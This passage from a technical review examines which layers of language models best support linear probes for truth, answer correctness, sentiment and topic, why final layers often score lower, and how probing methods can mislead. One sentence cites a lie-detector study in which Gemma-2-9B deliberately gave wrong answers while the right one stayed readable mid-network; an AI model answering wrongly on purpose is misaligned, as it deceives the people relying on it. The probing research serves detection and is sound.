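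Wu and Wei compared a single-layer probe on the last token with a probe that reads all layers at every token and scores the text as it goes along. For the 7B model, the single-layer probe has 3,584 weights and the all-layer probe has 100,352. With a million labels, the all-layer probe's AUROC was 0.08 higher in the 0.5B model but less than 0.005 higher in the 32B and 72B models, so one well-chosen layer is almost enough in a large model. With only 32 labels, the single-layer probe's AUROC was higher, by up to 0.28 in the 72B model.

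### Before and after the model answers

Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, ran layer sweeps for the correctness of a model's own answers on three sizes of Qwen3, the successor to Qwen2.5. They took questions from TriviaQA (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics word problems) and MedQA (multiple-choice medical exams). They read the model just before it started its answer and again after it finished, at the second-to-last token. This is the most direct comparison between predicting whether an answer will be correct and detecting whether a finished answer is correct.

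| | Before the answer: relative depth / layers from the end | After the answer: relative depth / layers from the end |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B (28 layers) | 0.68 / 9 | 0.68 / 9 |
| Qwen3-8B (36 layers) | 0.69 / 11 | 0.69 / 11 |
| Qwen3-32B (64 layers) | 0.83 / 11 | 0.89 / 7 |
| TriviaQA | 0.58 / 15 | 0.68 / 15 |
| GSM8K | 0.69 / 11 | 0.69 / 9 |
| MedQA | 0.83 / 9 | 0.89 / 3 |

The figures for each model are medians over the three datasets, and those for each dataset are medians over the three models. Whether the model has already answered makes little difference to the median best layer, which stayed at the same relative depth or moved later by up to 0.10. The differences between datasets are larger, and the best layer for MedQA was 0.21 to 0.25 later than for TriviaQA.

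Each median comes from only three values, and at least one value in the set is almost certainly noise. The linear probe for MedQA in Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, had an AUROC of 0.514, barely above chance, so its best layer is just the one that happened to score highest. This affects the medians for both MedQA and that model. The larger models' results on MedQA are more reliable, with AUROCs of 0.700 and 0.737.

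MedQA might peak late because its format requires the model to answer with a letter. In Wiegreffe and colleagues' experiments, the letter reached the last token only about 75% of the way through the network, so signs of how strongly the model favours its letter may be readable only in late layers. This explanation is less convincing for the reading before the answer, because the required format begins with the word "Answer", so the next token is not the letter. MedQA may also peak late because it is difficult, or because medical questions require different knowledge.

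Mrykhin and Malykh mainly aimed to improve linear probes by changing the model's input. They inserted a few extra vectors among the token embeddings and trained them together with the probe, leaving the model's own weights unchanged. This raised the AUROC in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, for example from 0.755 to 0.868 for Qwen3-32B on TriviaQA. The result shows that a model's activations can reveal more about correctness than an ordinary probe's score indicates. But the extra vectors alter the activations, so the new scores don't measure what was readable in the original run.

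### Relative depth or distance from the end?

Mrykhin and Malykh argue that the best layer is more stable when measured by its distance from the last layer than by its relative depth. Their results by model partly support this. Before the answer, the median best layer was 9 to 11 layers from the end in all three models, although the largest has more than twice as many layers as the smallest. Their results by dataset do not support it, because after the answer the distance was 15 layers for TriviaQA and 3 for MedQA.

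The Qwen2.5 models provide an independent test, although the label is whether a statement is true rather than whether an answer is correct. In the four smaller models, the best layer was 8 to 10 layers from the end, which fits the argument very well, but in the three larger ones it was 16 to 19 layers from the end.

Across the seven Qwen2.5 models, relative depth predicts the best layer more accurately on average than distance from the end does. The layer 70% of the way through the network is on average 2.2 layers from the best one. The layer 10 from the end is on average 3.7 layers away, and 10 is the fixed distance that works best for these models. The 72B model is an exception, where the 70% estimate is off by eight layers and the fixed distance by six.

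Relative depth and distance from the end are hard to tell apart in models with up to 36 layers, because the last 30% of such a network is only about 7 to 11 layers. In a 64-layer model, 70% depth is layer 45, while 10 layers from the end is layer 54. In Qwen2.5-32B, which has 64 layers, the best layer for truth was 45, which matches relative depth. In Qwen3-32B, which also has 64, the median best layer for predicting whether the model would succeed was 53, which nearly matches distance from the end.

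Neither measure can be a general rule. The two 32B models have the same number of layers, so a rule based only on that number would predict the same best layer for both, but their best layers were eight layers apart. The reason for the gap is unclear because the models were trained differently and the studies used different labels and questions.

### Predicting success from the question alone

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues looked only at forthcoming success, in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model three solved examples followed by a question, saved the vector at the question's last token, and then checked whether the model's answer was right. Their probe uses a single direction,

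w = μ_right − μ_wrong

where μ_right is the average vector for the questions the model went on to answer correctly, and μ_wrong is the average for the rest. A question's score measures how far its vector lies along w. Unlike logistic regression, this method has no weights to optimise, which makes overfitting less of a concern.

They chose the layer using 10,000 TriviaQA questions. The probes did poorly in the early layers and levelled off around the middle of the network, and the best layer usually lay between the middle and the end. Its exact position is uncertain by a few layers because they tested only every second layer in the smaller models and every fourth in the larger ones. Since performance levelled off, choosing the exact best layer matters less here than it did for truth in the small Qwen2.5 models, where the last layer was clearly worse.

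At the chosen layers, the AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.73 to 0.83. In five of the six models, a classifier did better using embeddings of the question from a separate OpenAI model instead of the model's own activations. Whether a model will answer correctly therefore depends partly on the question itself, since questions about obscure people are harder for every model. The activation probe had a clear advantage on new kinds of questions. In predicting whether a model would correctly name the country a city is in, it scored 0.73 to 0.88, compared with 0.66 to 0.71 for the embedding classifier.

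Even if success depends partly on the question, the early layers predict it poorly, probably because the words of a question show its subject but not how much information the model has stored about the person or place it names. Geva and colleagues found that models gather information about an entity over many layers, and a probe can hardly detect that a model has recalled a lot about someone before the model has done so. The scores fit this explanation. Among the birth-year questions that Mistral 7B answered correctly, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had the highest scores. Questions tended to have very low scores when models replied that they didn't know.

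The result applies mainly to factual questions. The direction learned from TriviaQA was nearly useless on GSM8K, with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.60. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset generally worked reasonably well, but the directions they learned from the smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to each other. Mrykhin and Malykh found similarly poor transfer in Gemma 3 12B, where linear probes trained on two of their datasets scored only 0.51 to 0.57 on the third. Probes labelled "correctness" may be detecting different things in different datasets, and there is no reason to expect these all to be most readable at the same depth.

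### Reasoning errors and factual errors

*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) compares depths for a related label, whether an answer supplied by the researchers is right. The model reads a question with each possible answer in turn. A detector scores each answer and succeeds if the right one scores highest.

The detector is more complicated than a linear probe. One part follows how the activations change from layer to layer through the whole network. Two other parts read the direction of the activation vectors at selected layers. One keeps the directions in detail, and the other replaces them with the nearest of 128 learned patterns. The researchers trained the detector on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B. They then retrained it using different layers for the two parts that read directions.

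| Layers read | Accuracy on eight reasoning tests | Accuracy on four factual tests |
|---|---|---|
| Early third (six layers) | 63.7% | 52.5% |
| Middle third (six layers) | 75.6% | 61.3% |
| Late third (six layers) | 69.5% | 57.3% |
| All 32 layers | 74.0% | 63.7% |

Without the two parts that read directions, the detector averaged 63.1% on the reasoning tests. Reading the early layers added almost nothing to that average, while reading the middle layers added 12.5 percentage points. Reading all the layers was slightly worse than reading six from the middle third.

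Reading all the layers worked best on the factual tests, and the paper concludes that late layers help on these tests but aren't needed for reasoning, though the evidence for this is weak. The late third on its own did worse than the middle third on factual tests too. Most of the advantage from reading all layers came from one test, FACTOR-expert, where accuracy rose from 64.4% to 72.0%, a difference of about 18 of its 236 questions. Reading all layers also gives the detector more parameters and adds the early layers as well as the late ones. Late layers may contribute something on factual tests, but the middle ones appear to be more useful for both kinds of error.

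The study's ordinary linear probes are easier to compare with the other results. For each of six reasoning datasets, the researchers tried all 32 layers and kept the one that worked best on held-out questions, which was always between layers 13 and 16 (a relative depth of 0.41 to 0.50). Linear probes trained on the factual datasets peaked at layer 12 or 16, but the researchers tried only six layers for these. This is further evidence against a special role for late layers in factual tasks. It also puts the best layer well before the relative depth of 0.64 to 0.80 that Wu and Wei found.

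### What the studies have in common

All these studies put the best layer beyond the first third of the network, but they don't agree on a narrow range.

| Study | Label | Models | Relative depth of the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Wei | Truth of a statement | Qwen2.5 | 0.64 to 0.80 |
| Mrykhin and Malykh | Correctness of the model's answer | Qwen3 | 0.68 to 0.89 (medians by model) |
| Mrykhin and Malykh | Success of a forthcoming answer | Qwen3 | 0.68 to 0.83 (medians by model) |
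| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Success of a forthcoming answer | Six models | Usually between 0.5 and 1 |
| *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction* | Correctness of a supplied answer | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 to 0.50 (reasoning datasets) |

A relative depth of about 0.7 is a sensible place to start for the Qwen models, but the middle of the network may be better for Llama-3.1-8B.

The model family could explain this difference. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) also found a best layer halfway through Llama-3.1-8B, at layer 16 of 32. They probed for whether a mathematics problem can be solved at all, using tokens from the model's written response. But the depth they used varied within the Qwen family, from halfway through Qwen3-4B (layer 18 of 36) to three-quarters of the way through Qwen3-30B (layer 36 of 48). These two models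 differ in design as well as size, because Qwen3-30B activates only part of its network for each token.

The best layer can also vary widely between studies of the same model. On the Eedi mathematics questions, Kavuri and colleagues' correctness probe for Llama-3.1-8B peaked at layer 31 of 32, about twice as deep as the peak for the linear probes in the reasoning-error study. Both studies tested probes for whether a supplied option was right, so neither the model family nor the general type of label can explain the gap. However, the studies used different questions and measures of success. Kavuri and colleagues' probe had to classify each option on its own, while the reasoning-error probes only had to rank the right option above the others for the same question. Kavuri and colleagues also used compressed weights for this model. Noise in choosing the best layer may explain part of the gap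 too, especially where probe performance changes little from layer to layer.

The best layer differs between datasets, but the best available comparison doesn't suggest that this is because harder questions take more layers to work out. The reasoning-error study selected layer 14 for both ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, which contain the same kind of school science questions, sorted by difficulty. MedQA and TriviaQA differ in format and subject as well as difficulty, so comparing them can't show whether difficulty affects the best layer.

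Probing every layer in several model families with the same statements would separate the effect of the model family from that of the dataset. Wu and Wei trained probes on their truth statements in 20 models from five families, but outside Qwen2.5 they compared only five to eight preset depths in each model.

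## Why the last layers are often worse than the middle ones

In Qwen2.5, Wu and Wei's truth probes scored highest 64% to 80% of the way through the network and lower in the layers after that. This decline needs explaining because information in the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. The last layers may turn the vectors towards the next token, or discard information that isn't needed to predict it. The vectors may also become so large or so uneven that a linear probe is harder to fit.

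### How much worse is the last layer?

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several language models on 32 tasks from MTEB, a standard benchmark for vectors that represent whole texts. The models included Pythia and Llama 3, which predict the next token; BERT, which fills in missing words; and Mamba, which carries information along the text in a running state instead of using attention. Ten of the tasks train a simple classifier on the vectors, much like a linear probe. The others compare the vectors directly, for example to find texts with similar meanings.

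On nearly every task, some intermediate layer performed better than the last one. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. An earlier version of the work, *Does Representation Matter?* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2024), gives average scores for three models.

| Model | Last layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 49.8% | 53.3% |
| Mamba 130M | 46.9% | 50.9% |
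| LLM2Vec 8B (adapted from Llama 3) | 64.7% | 66.8% |

The gains in these three models are 2 to 4 points, so 16% is far from typical. The gains are also slightly inflated, because Skean and colleagues picked the best layer using the same scores they report.

In Pythia 410M, a layer other than the last was best on 96.6% of the tasks. This is weak evidence that the last layer is worse, because the model has 24 layers, and if they were all equally good and differed only by chance, another layer would still be best on 23 tasks out of 24, or about 96%. The average scores are better evidence that the last layer is worse. They also show that it retains most of the information a simple classifier can use.

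### Do the last layers turn towards the next token?

The logit lens shows how closely a layer's vectors match the model's vocabulary. For an intermediate vector h, it computes

softmax(U · Norm(h))

where U is the unembedding and Norm is the rescaling that the model applies just before it. At the last layer, the result is the model's actual prediction. A blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 and found that the predictions in GPT-2 moved fairly steadily towards the final one, as *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) recounts. In early layers, the top predictions are mostly common tokens, and later layers replace them with rarer ones that fit the context, according to *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025).

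In the models that Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, the vectors in later layers became better for predicting the next token but worse for linear probes. They measured prediction by the logit lens's perplexity on Wikipedia text, where a perplexity of 20 means as much uncertainty as choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Perplexity fell from over 10,000 in the early layers to between 10 and 25 at the end, and in several models the sharpest improvement came in the last 15% of the network. Linear probes on the same models, trained on school science questions and other tasks, peaked at 25% to 75% of the depth and then declined.

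This timing fits the first explanation, but turning the vectors can't hurt a linear probe by itself. Suppose that the late vector is h′ = A h, where h is the middle vector and A is a matrix that can be inverted. If a probe with weights w works in the middle, then

w · h = (A⁻ᵀ w) · h′

so a probe with weights A⁻ᵀ w gives exactly the same scores at the end. Since a layer sweep trains a new probe at every layer, it can find these new weights.

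Some of the change between middle and late layers seems to be of this harmless kind. The tuned lens, a refinement of the logit lens, learns a matrix and an offset for each layer that translate its vectors into the form the last layer uses. It decodes the intermediate layers more faithfully than the logit lens, so a linear translation captures part of the difference between those layers and the last one.

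The next-token signal can make a probe less accurate if it grows and overlaps with the label. Suppose the label adds +1 or −1 along some direction, and everything else along it varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5. A probe that reads only this direction is right about 98% of the time. If the next-token signal raises the standard deviation to 3, accuracy drops to 63%, even though the label's contribution hasn't changed. A probe can avoid the interference by using other directions, but few may be free of it, because the vectors have far fewer coordinates than the vocabulary has tokens.

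If this is right, the decline should shrink when the next token expresses the label. Some embedding methods do this with a prompt that asks for the meaning of a text in one word, then read the vector from which the model would predict that word. *ReverseEOL* (2026) tested two prompt-based methods on three models with about 7 billion parameters, using tasks that compare the meanings of sentences. The second-to-last layer was the best or very close to it, far later than the mid-depth peaks that Skean and colleagues found. The last layer was still worse, so something else must also contribute to the decline there.

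When Gemma-2-9B was about to give a wrong answer on purpose, the right answer was readable at layer 24 of 43 but hardly at all near the output, according to *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026).

### Do they discard information?

A model that has processed "artery" no longer has to keep the exact word once it has the information to predict the next one. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to identify the token at each position. Accuracy was high in the first layers, fell to its lowest around the middle, recovered somewhat and then fell again near the end. The last drop is what we would expect if the model discards the word's identity. But the recovery means that the information in the middle had only become harder to read, and the same could be true at the end.

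*Where meaning lives* (2026) found that the word properties psychologists measure were rarely most readable in the last layers. These layers may discard some of the information. If a more flexible probe on the last layer recovered the lost accuracy, though, discarded information couldn't be the cause.

Skean and colleagues propose a different role for discarding. In their account, the middle layers do well because they have compressed the text, dropping irrelevant detail while keeping what matters. They measure compression by prompt entropy. For the token vectors of one prompt, they calculate how much of the total squared length lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions, chosen so that the first captures as much as possible. If these shares are p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

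−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The entropy of a layer's representations is low when a few directions dominate them. In Pythia, it dips in the middle layers, near those that score best on MTEB.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues traced this dip to the first token, usually a marker for the start of the text. In many models, its vector becomes enormous in the early layers and remains so through the middle. They proved that one such vector is enough to produce low entropy. For example, if the first vector has length 100 and the other 99 have length 1, at least 99% of the total squared length (10,000/10,099) lies along one direction, however varied the other tokens are. When they prevented the first vector from growing in Llama-3-8B, the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02.

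This weakens the compression account considerably. The first token's vector contains nothing about the rest of the text, so its size doesn't show that the other vectors have lost irrelevant detail. The first token could still matter indirectly. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, who do think compression helps classification, found that many attention heads in the middle layers attend mainly to this token, which stops them from mixing information between the other tokens.

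Rizwan and colleagues found the reverse of what the compression account predicts. They tested Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two embedding models on MTEB. Classification scores dipped at 40% to 60% of the models' depth, where entropy was lowest, and peaked in the last few layers, though not always in the very last. One of the embedding models showed a similar dip even though its entropy hardly changed with depth, so performance evidently doesn't always vary with compression.

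### Sixty percent of the way through

Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, provide the best evidence on scale, because they probed several points inside each layer. Before attention, and again before the feedforward block, the model makes a normalised copy of the residual stream. In the models they tested, coordinate i of the copy is

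gᵢ hᵢ / √(mean of all hⱼ²)

where gᵢ is a multiplier learned in training. The block reads this copy instead of the stream itself. As *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out, the stream can therefore grow very large at almost no cost to the calculation.

Odonnat and colleagues tested nine models on 24 classification tasks from a multilingual version of MTEB, covering 31 languages. The models have 284 layers in total, and they probed eight points in each layer, using more than 54,000 probes. For each text, they averaged the vectors over all tokens except special ones such as the start marker. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

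| Model | Last layer, residual stream | 60% depth, residual stream | 60% depth, second normalised copy | Best point anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.5 | 56.1 | 57.6 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.6 | 56.7 | 59.4 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | 58.3 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3 1B | 56.6 | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3 3B | 58.9 | 59.7 | 61.1 | 61.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9 | 61.3 | 62.3 | 62.8 |
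| Gemma 3 1B | 59.1 | 59.3 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9 | 61.7 | 63.1 | 63.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5 | 62.6 | 64.2 | 64.3 |

The second normalised copy, which feeds the feedforward block, was best at about 70% of the depth in Qwen3 and about 50% in Llama 3 and Gemma 3. Odonnat and colleagues suggest reading it at 60% of the depth in any model. This gained 2.44 points on average over the last layer's residual stream and recovered 86% of the gain from the best point anywhere. The best layer of the residual stream recovered only 39%, even when they chose it separately for each model. They chose the 60% rule after seeing the results for these nine models, so it may do slightly worse on others.

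Moving from the last layer of the ordinary residual stream to 60% depth, with nothing else changed, gained only about 0.5 points. The conflict with Rizwan and colleagues is therefore smaller than it first appears.

### Is scale the cause?

The normalised copy contains almost no information that the stream lacks. For a single token, it is the same vector with its length changed and its coordinates multiplied by different factors, and an ideal linear probe could compensate for those factors. The copy's advantage must therefore come mainly from being easier for the probe to use.

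Differences in scale between coordinates matter because the probe is penalised for large weights. The usual form of logistic regression minimises the total error plus half the sum of the squared weights. Suppose there are 16 training examples and two classes, and one coordinate is +1 or −1 depending on the label. A weight of 3 adds a penalty of 4.5 and cuts the error from about 11 to less than 1. If the coordinate is only +0.01 or −0.01, the same improvement needs a weight of 300, which adds a penalty of 45,000. The probe will barely use this coordinate and will rely on larger ones, whether or not they are informative.

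The procedure that Odonnat and colleagues used for language models makes such problems likely. They train each probe on only 8 to 16 examples per label, stop after at most 100 steps, and don't mention standardising the coordinates. Although the fitting problem is convex, a solver can run out of steps before reaching the best fit, especially when the coordinates differ greatly in size. Averaging also gives more weight to tokens with long vectors, unless the model normalises them first.

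In their image experiments, they did standardise every coordinate, and the second normalised copy was the best point in only 9.3% of 270 comparisons. This fits the idea that standardising removes that copy's advantage, though the image models were also trained differently and had far more labelled examples. Kavuri and colleagues also standardised, and they often found the highest scores for misconceptions and mathematical concepts at the last layer of a language model.

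The length of the vectors seems to matter less than the differences between their coordinates. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on seven models with up to 70 billion parameters. Probes did about as well on vectors scaled to length 1, and probes given only the length were close to chance. But this scaling keeps the proportions between coordinates, so it doesn't test whether a few very large coordinates interfere with the probes.

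Scale can't explain the whole decline. If it were the only cause, reading the last layer's normalised copy should fix the problem. But in eight of the nine language models, no point inside the last layer gained more than the best residual-stream layer, and the last layer recovered only 39% of the possible gain on average. Recovering the rest requires moving to an earlier layer.

### Changing what the model is trained to do

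If the last layers are worse because they are specialized for the training objective, the decline should disappear when the objective matches the label. Odonnat and colleagues tested this on an image model with 86 million parameters, trained to sort pictures into about 21,000 categories. They probed its layers before and after fine-tuning it on each of four datasets: a set of flower images, CIFAR-10, and two versions of CIFAR-10 with heavily altered contrast or added noise.

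Before fine-tuning, the last layers did well on the flowers and the ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, which resemble the model's original training data. The middle layers did better on the altered pictures. After fine-tuning on the probes' task, accuracy rose steadily towards the last layer on all four datasets.

The fine-tuning experiment is the most direct evidence that the decline depends on what the model has learned to do, because the architecture stayed the same. Scale probably doesn't explain the original peaks, if these probes used standardised coordinates like the other image probes. The experiment can't distinguish turning from discarding, since fine-tuning could undo either, and it used only one fairly small image model. Something similar may happen in language models. Doimo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on exam questions made representations in the late layers cluster more clearly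 by answer letter.

The image model peaked at mid-depth without being trained to predict the next piece of its input, so such a peak doesn't require that kind of training. Skean and colleagues had suggested that it might. They probed five image models on ImageNet, a large set of ordinary photographs, and only the one that predicts the next patch of a picture peaked in the middle. Accuracy in the other four rose to the end. On Quickdraw, a set of simple sketches, Odonnat and colleagues found that intermediate layers did better than the last in all four image-model families they tested, only one of which learns by predicting the next piece. A mismatch between the training and the probed task explains both results better than next-piece prediction alone.

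### Labels of the text itself also peak late

None of the 24 language tasks requires the model to answer a question. The labels describe the text itself, for example a news story's topic or a review's sentiment, so they are much like input metadata. Yet the best average depth was between 50% and 70%, close to where Wu and Wei's truth probes peaked in the Qwen family. Input metadata may become readable early, but these results give no reason to think that probes usually read it best in the early layers.

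The results differ greatly between kinds of label, which the average doesn't show. Ten of the tasks concern topics, eight concern sentiment, and the other six include sarcasm, clickbait and grammatical errors. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with the last layer's residual stream, averaged over the nine models.

| Label | Residual stream at 60% depth | Second normalised copy at 60% depth |
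|---|---|---|
| Topic (10 tasks) | −1.2 points | +1.3 points |
| Sentiment (8 tasks) | +3.8 points | +5.3 points |
| Other (6 tasks) | −1.1 points | +0.5 points |

Most of the middle layers' advantage comes from sentiment. The normalised copy gained 10.9 points on Polish reviews but lost 2.2 on tweet topics. Topics are the labels closest to a question's subject, and for them the ordinary residual stream was slightly better at the last layer than at 60% depth. So a late decline in how well probes read truth or sentiment doesn't imply a similar decline for the subject.

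Probe accuracy can also peak later for a text's topic than for its sentiment. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) probed diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Topic accuracy was highest at layer 23 of 28 in Dream and layer 28 of 32 in LLaDA. The paper's explanation for the late peak is that identifying a topic requires combining evidence from many words. In Dream, sentiment accuracy was already 88.5% at the first layer tested and reached 95.0% by layer 8.

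## How the probing method can change which layer looks best

Every layer sweep has a highest-scoring layer, even when all layers are equally good. A layer can also score highest only because the probe learned to do the task itself or used a clue in the questions that happens to correlate with the label.

### Small differences between layers

Suppose a probe gets 95% of 500 test questions right. The standard error measures how much this score would vary between different sets of questions. Here it is

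√(0.95 × 0.05 / 500) ≈ 0.0097

or about one percentage point. A gap of half a point between two layers therefore means very little.

The comparison is more precise when both layers are tested on the same questions, because only the questions on which the two probes disagree affect the gap. Suppose they disagree on 20 questions, and the layer 14 probe is right on 13 of them and the layer 20 probe on the other seven. The gap is six questions, or 1.2 points, with a standard error of about √20/500, or 0.9 points. This is still weak evidence that layer 14 is better.

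Picking the layer with the highest score exaggerates that layer's accuracy. If 32 layers all had a true accuracy of 95% and their errors were independent, the highest score would be about 97% on average. Neighbouring layers tend to make the same mistakes, so the exaggeration is smaller in practice.

Real curves are often this flat. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) probed three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters at ten depths. Their probes predicted whether an answer was true, whether a review was positive, and whether the model would fail to answer a question correctly in six attempts. At one-eighth of the depth, the AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.92. From three-eighths upward, it varied by less than 0.03 for each combination of label and model.

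When a probe's scores are nearly flat across layers, its peak layer can suggest a difference that hardly exists. In Llama-3.1-8B, the truth probe scored highest at layer 14 and the probe for failed answers at layer 28. But the failed-answer probe scored 0.915 at layer 14 and 0.921 at layer 28, and the intervals around those scores overlap. The truth probe's score fell from 0.960 to 0.937 between the same layers, which is probably a real decline.

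A peak is even less informative when several layers reach the maximum score. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) probed three models for truth on four datasets. In Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe peaked between layers 13 and 17 on three datasets and at layer 32, the last, on the fourth. The fourth dataset consists of simple statements about facts such as capitals and chemical symbols. Aiersilan rightly calls that peak arbitrary, because the AUROC reached 1.000 in several late layers.

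The same problem probably affects another dataset, HaluEval, where the linear probe for Qwen2.5-7B peaked at layer 19 with 0.997 and a small neural network peaked at layer 25 with 0.998. Each dataset had 400 items, with 20% used for testing, so a difference of 0.001 is far too small to matter. Harder questions would help, as would a measure that includes the probe's confidence, because it would keep changing even after the probe classified every item correctly.

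The simplest remedy for flat curves is to report the whole curve with intervals. If there is room for only two numbers, they should be the ends of a range of layers. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) lists every layer whose accuracy is within one standard deviation of the peak, measured across five test splits. In Qwen3-1.7B (28 layers), a correctness probe peaked at layer 18 on all 784 questions and at layer 7 on the 153 questions about obscure facts. The range for those 153 questions ran from layer 1 to layer 28, so the earlier peak is weak evidence that correctness is readable earlier for obscure facts.

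### Choosing the layer on separate questions

Researchers can avoid an exaggerated peak score by choosing the layer on one set of questions and scoring it on another. When questions are scarce, they can rotate which set they use for scoring. Acharya and colleagues divided their words into three groups and scored each group at the layer that did best on the other two. The ordinary peak score was 0.001 to 0.019 higher, depending on the task. In a similar check, *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) found an exaggeration of at most 0.010.

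These corrections are small, but others can be much larger. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) probed models trained on recordings of brain activity. Choosing the layer on separate data instead of the test data lowered the peak score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In nine of 36 comparisons, a middle layer chosen on the test data appeared to beat the output, but the layer chosen on separate data did clearly worse than the output. This check is especially important for claims that middle layers are better than the last one, because they compare the best of many layers with a single fixed layer.

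Choosing the layer on test data inflates scores, so it can't explain low scores. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) makes this point about its finding that some probes transfer poorly to new subject areas. When testing whether a probe beats chance, it also divides the usual 5% threshold by 49, the number of layers. Without this correction, two or three layers would pass by luck on average.

### Where a score peaks and where it rises

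The layer with the highest score may have added very little to it. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, separated the two in 12-layer BERT models for seven languages. Their probes were small neural networks that read each word's own vector. For each layer i, they calculated

gain = accuracy with layers i and i − 1 together − accuracy with layer i − 1 alone

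Because the probe is given both layers, a layer isn't penalized for dropping information that the previous layer still had. They then divided each positive gain by the sum of all positive gains to get each layer's share of the total.

One task was to find the word that a given word depends on grammatically. Accuracy peaked at layer 6.1 on average, but the largest gain came at layer 2.1. For parts of speech, the first three layers contributed about 76% of the total gain.

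The two measures can even put labels in opposite orders. Kunz and Kuhlmann probed BERT on words in their most common role and words in a less common one, such as "love" when it is a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. The common roles peaked earlier, at layer 3.6 on average compared with 6.1 for the less common roles. But the less common roles had their largest gain earlier, at layer 1.3 compared with 2.1.

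In the invented sweep near the beginning of this reference, the probe for a question's subject peaked at layer 20, but 82% of its rise above chance had happened by layer 3. The peak layer is the right place to put a probe, but the gain in accuracy at each layer is a better guide to which layers make the label readable. An emergence threshold is a rougher measure of the same thing.

Gains are also noisier than scores, because each one is the difference between two uncertain numbers. Counting only positive gains makes this worse. If accuracy fluctuates by a point from layer to layer without rising overall, each increase counts as a contribution and the decreases don't cancel it. Small gains in the late layers should therefore carry little weight.

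### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe trained on enough examples can learn things that the model doesn't represent. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the random-label test that Li and Subramani later used, and called it a control task. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to identify parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, a 2018 language model, and then trained new probes on labels that gave every word a fixed, random part of speech. Accuracy on the random labels, called control accuracy, shows how well a probe can memorise individual words. Selectivity is accuracy on the real labels minus control accuracy.

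| Probe | ELMo layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The neural network was barely better than the linear probe on the real task but far better at memorising, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes. A related reason, given in *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026), is that a more powerful probe can make an answer seem readable at an earlier layer, because the probe computes part of the answer itself.

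The best layer also depended on the measure, with layer 1 higher in accuracy and layer 2 higher in selectivity. Layer 2's accuracy was 0.6 points lower on the real task and 6.0 points lower on the control task, so its selectivity was higher only because probes were less able to memorise the control labels from it. Word identity is usually harder to read from later layers, so selectivity will tend to favour those layers even when the label is no easier to read from them.

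*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are unlike real language because each word always has the same label, whereas "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best model for such a task only memorises. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) found negative selectivity for two grammatical labels, because these depend on context and were harder to read than the word's identity.

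Selectivity is therefore more useful for rejecting a result than for choosing a layer. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), probes made of small neural networks had the right colour of an object among their top ten guesses at least 82% of the time in each of six models. Probes trained on the control labels did as well or better in all six, so the high scores were not evidence that the models represented the colour.

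In a sweep over whole questions, a similar control would give each entity or narrow topic a random label and keep that label for every question about it. Shuffling labels across individual questions is a weaker test because it can expose an error in the procedure but not how much a probe gains from recognising a familiar entity.

Another useful control is the same network with random weights. In the study of brain recordings, one model's middle layer beat its output by 0.202, even when the layer was chosen on separate data. The untrained version had a similar curve across layers, so the advantage came from the network's design rather than its training.

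### Does the probe find a sum or calculate it?

In arithmetic, a probe might read the two numbers and add them itself. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tested this in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, using Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. They gave the model 800 additions of three-digit numbers, such as "327+471=", and probed the vector at the equals sign for the first digit of the correct sum. Several kinds of probe exceeded 90% accuracy in the last layers, even though the model got the first digit wrong in about half of the problems.

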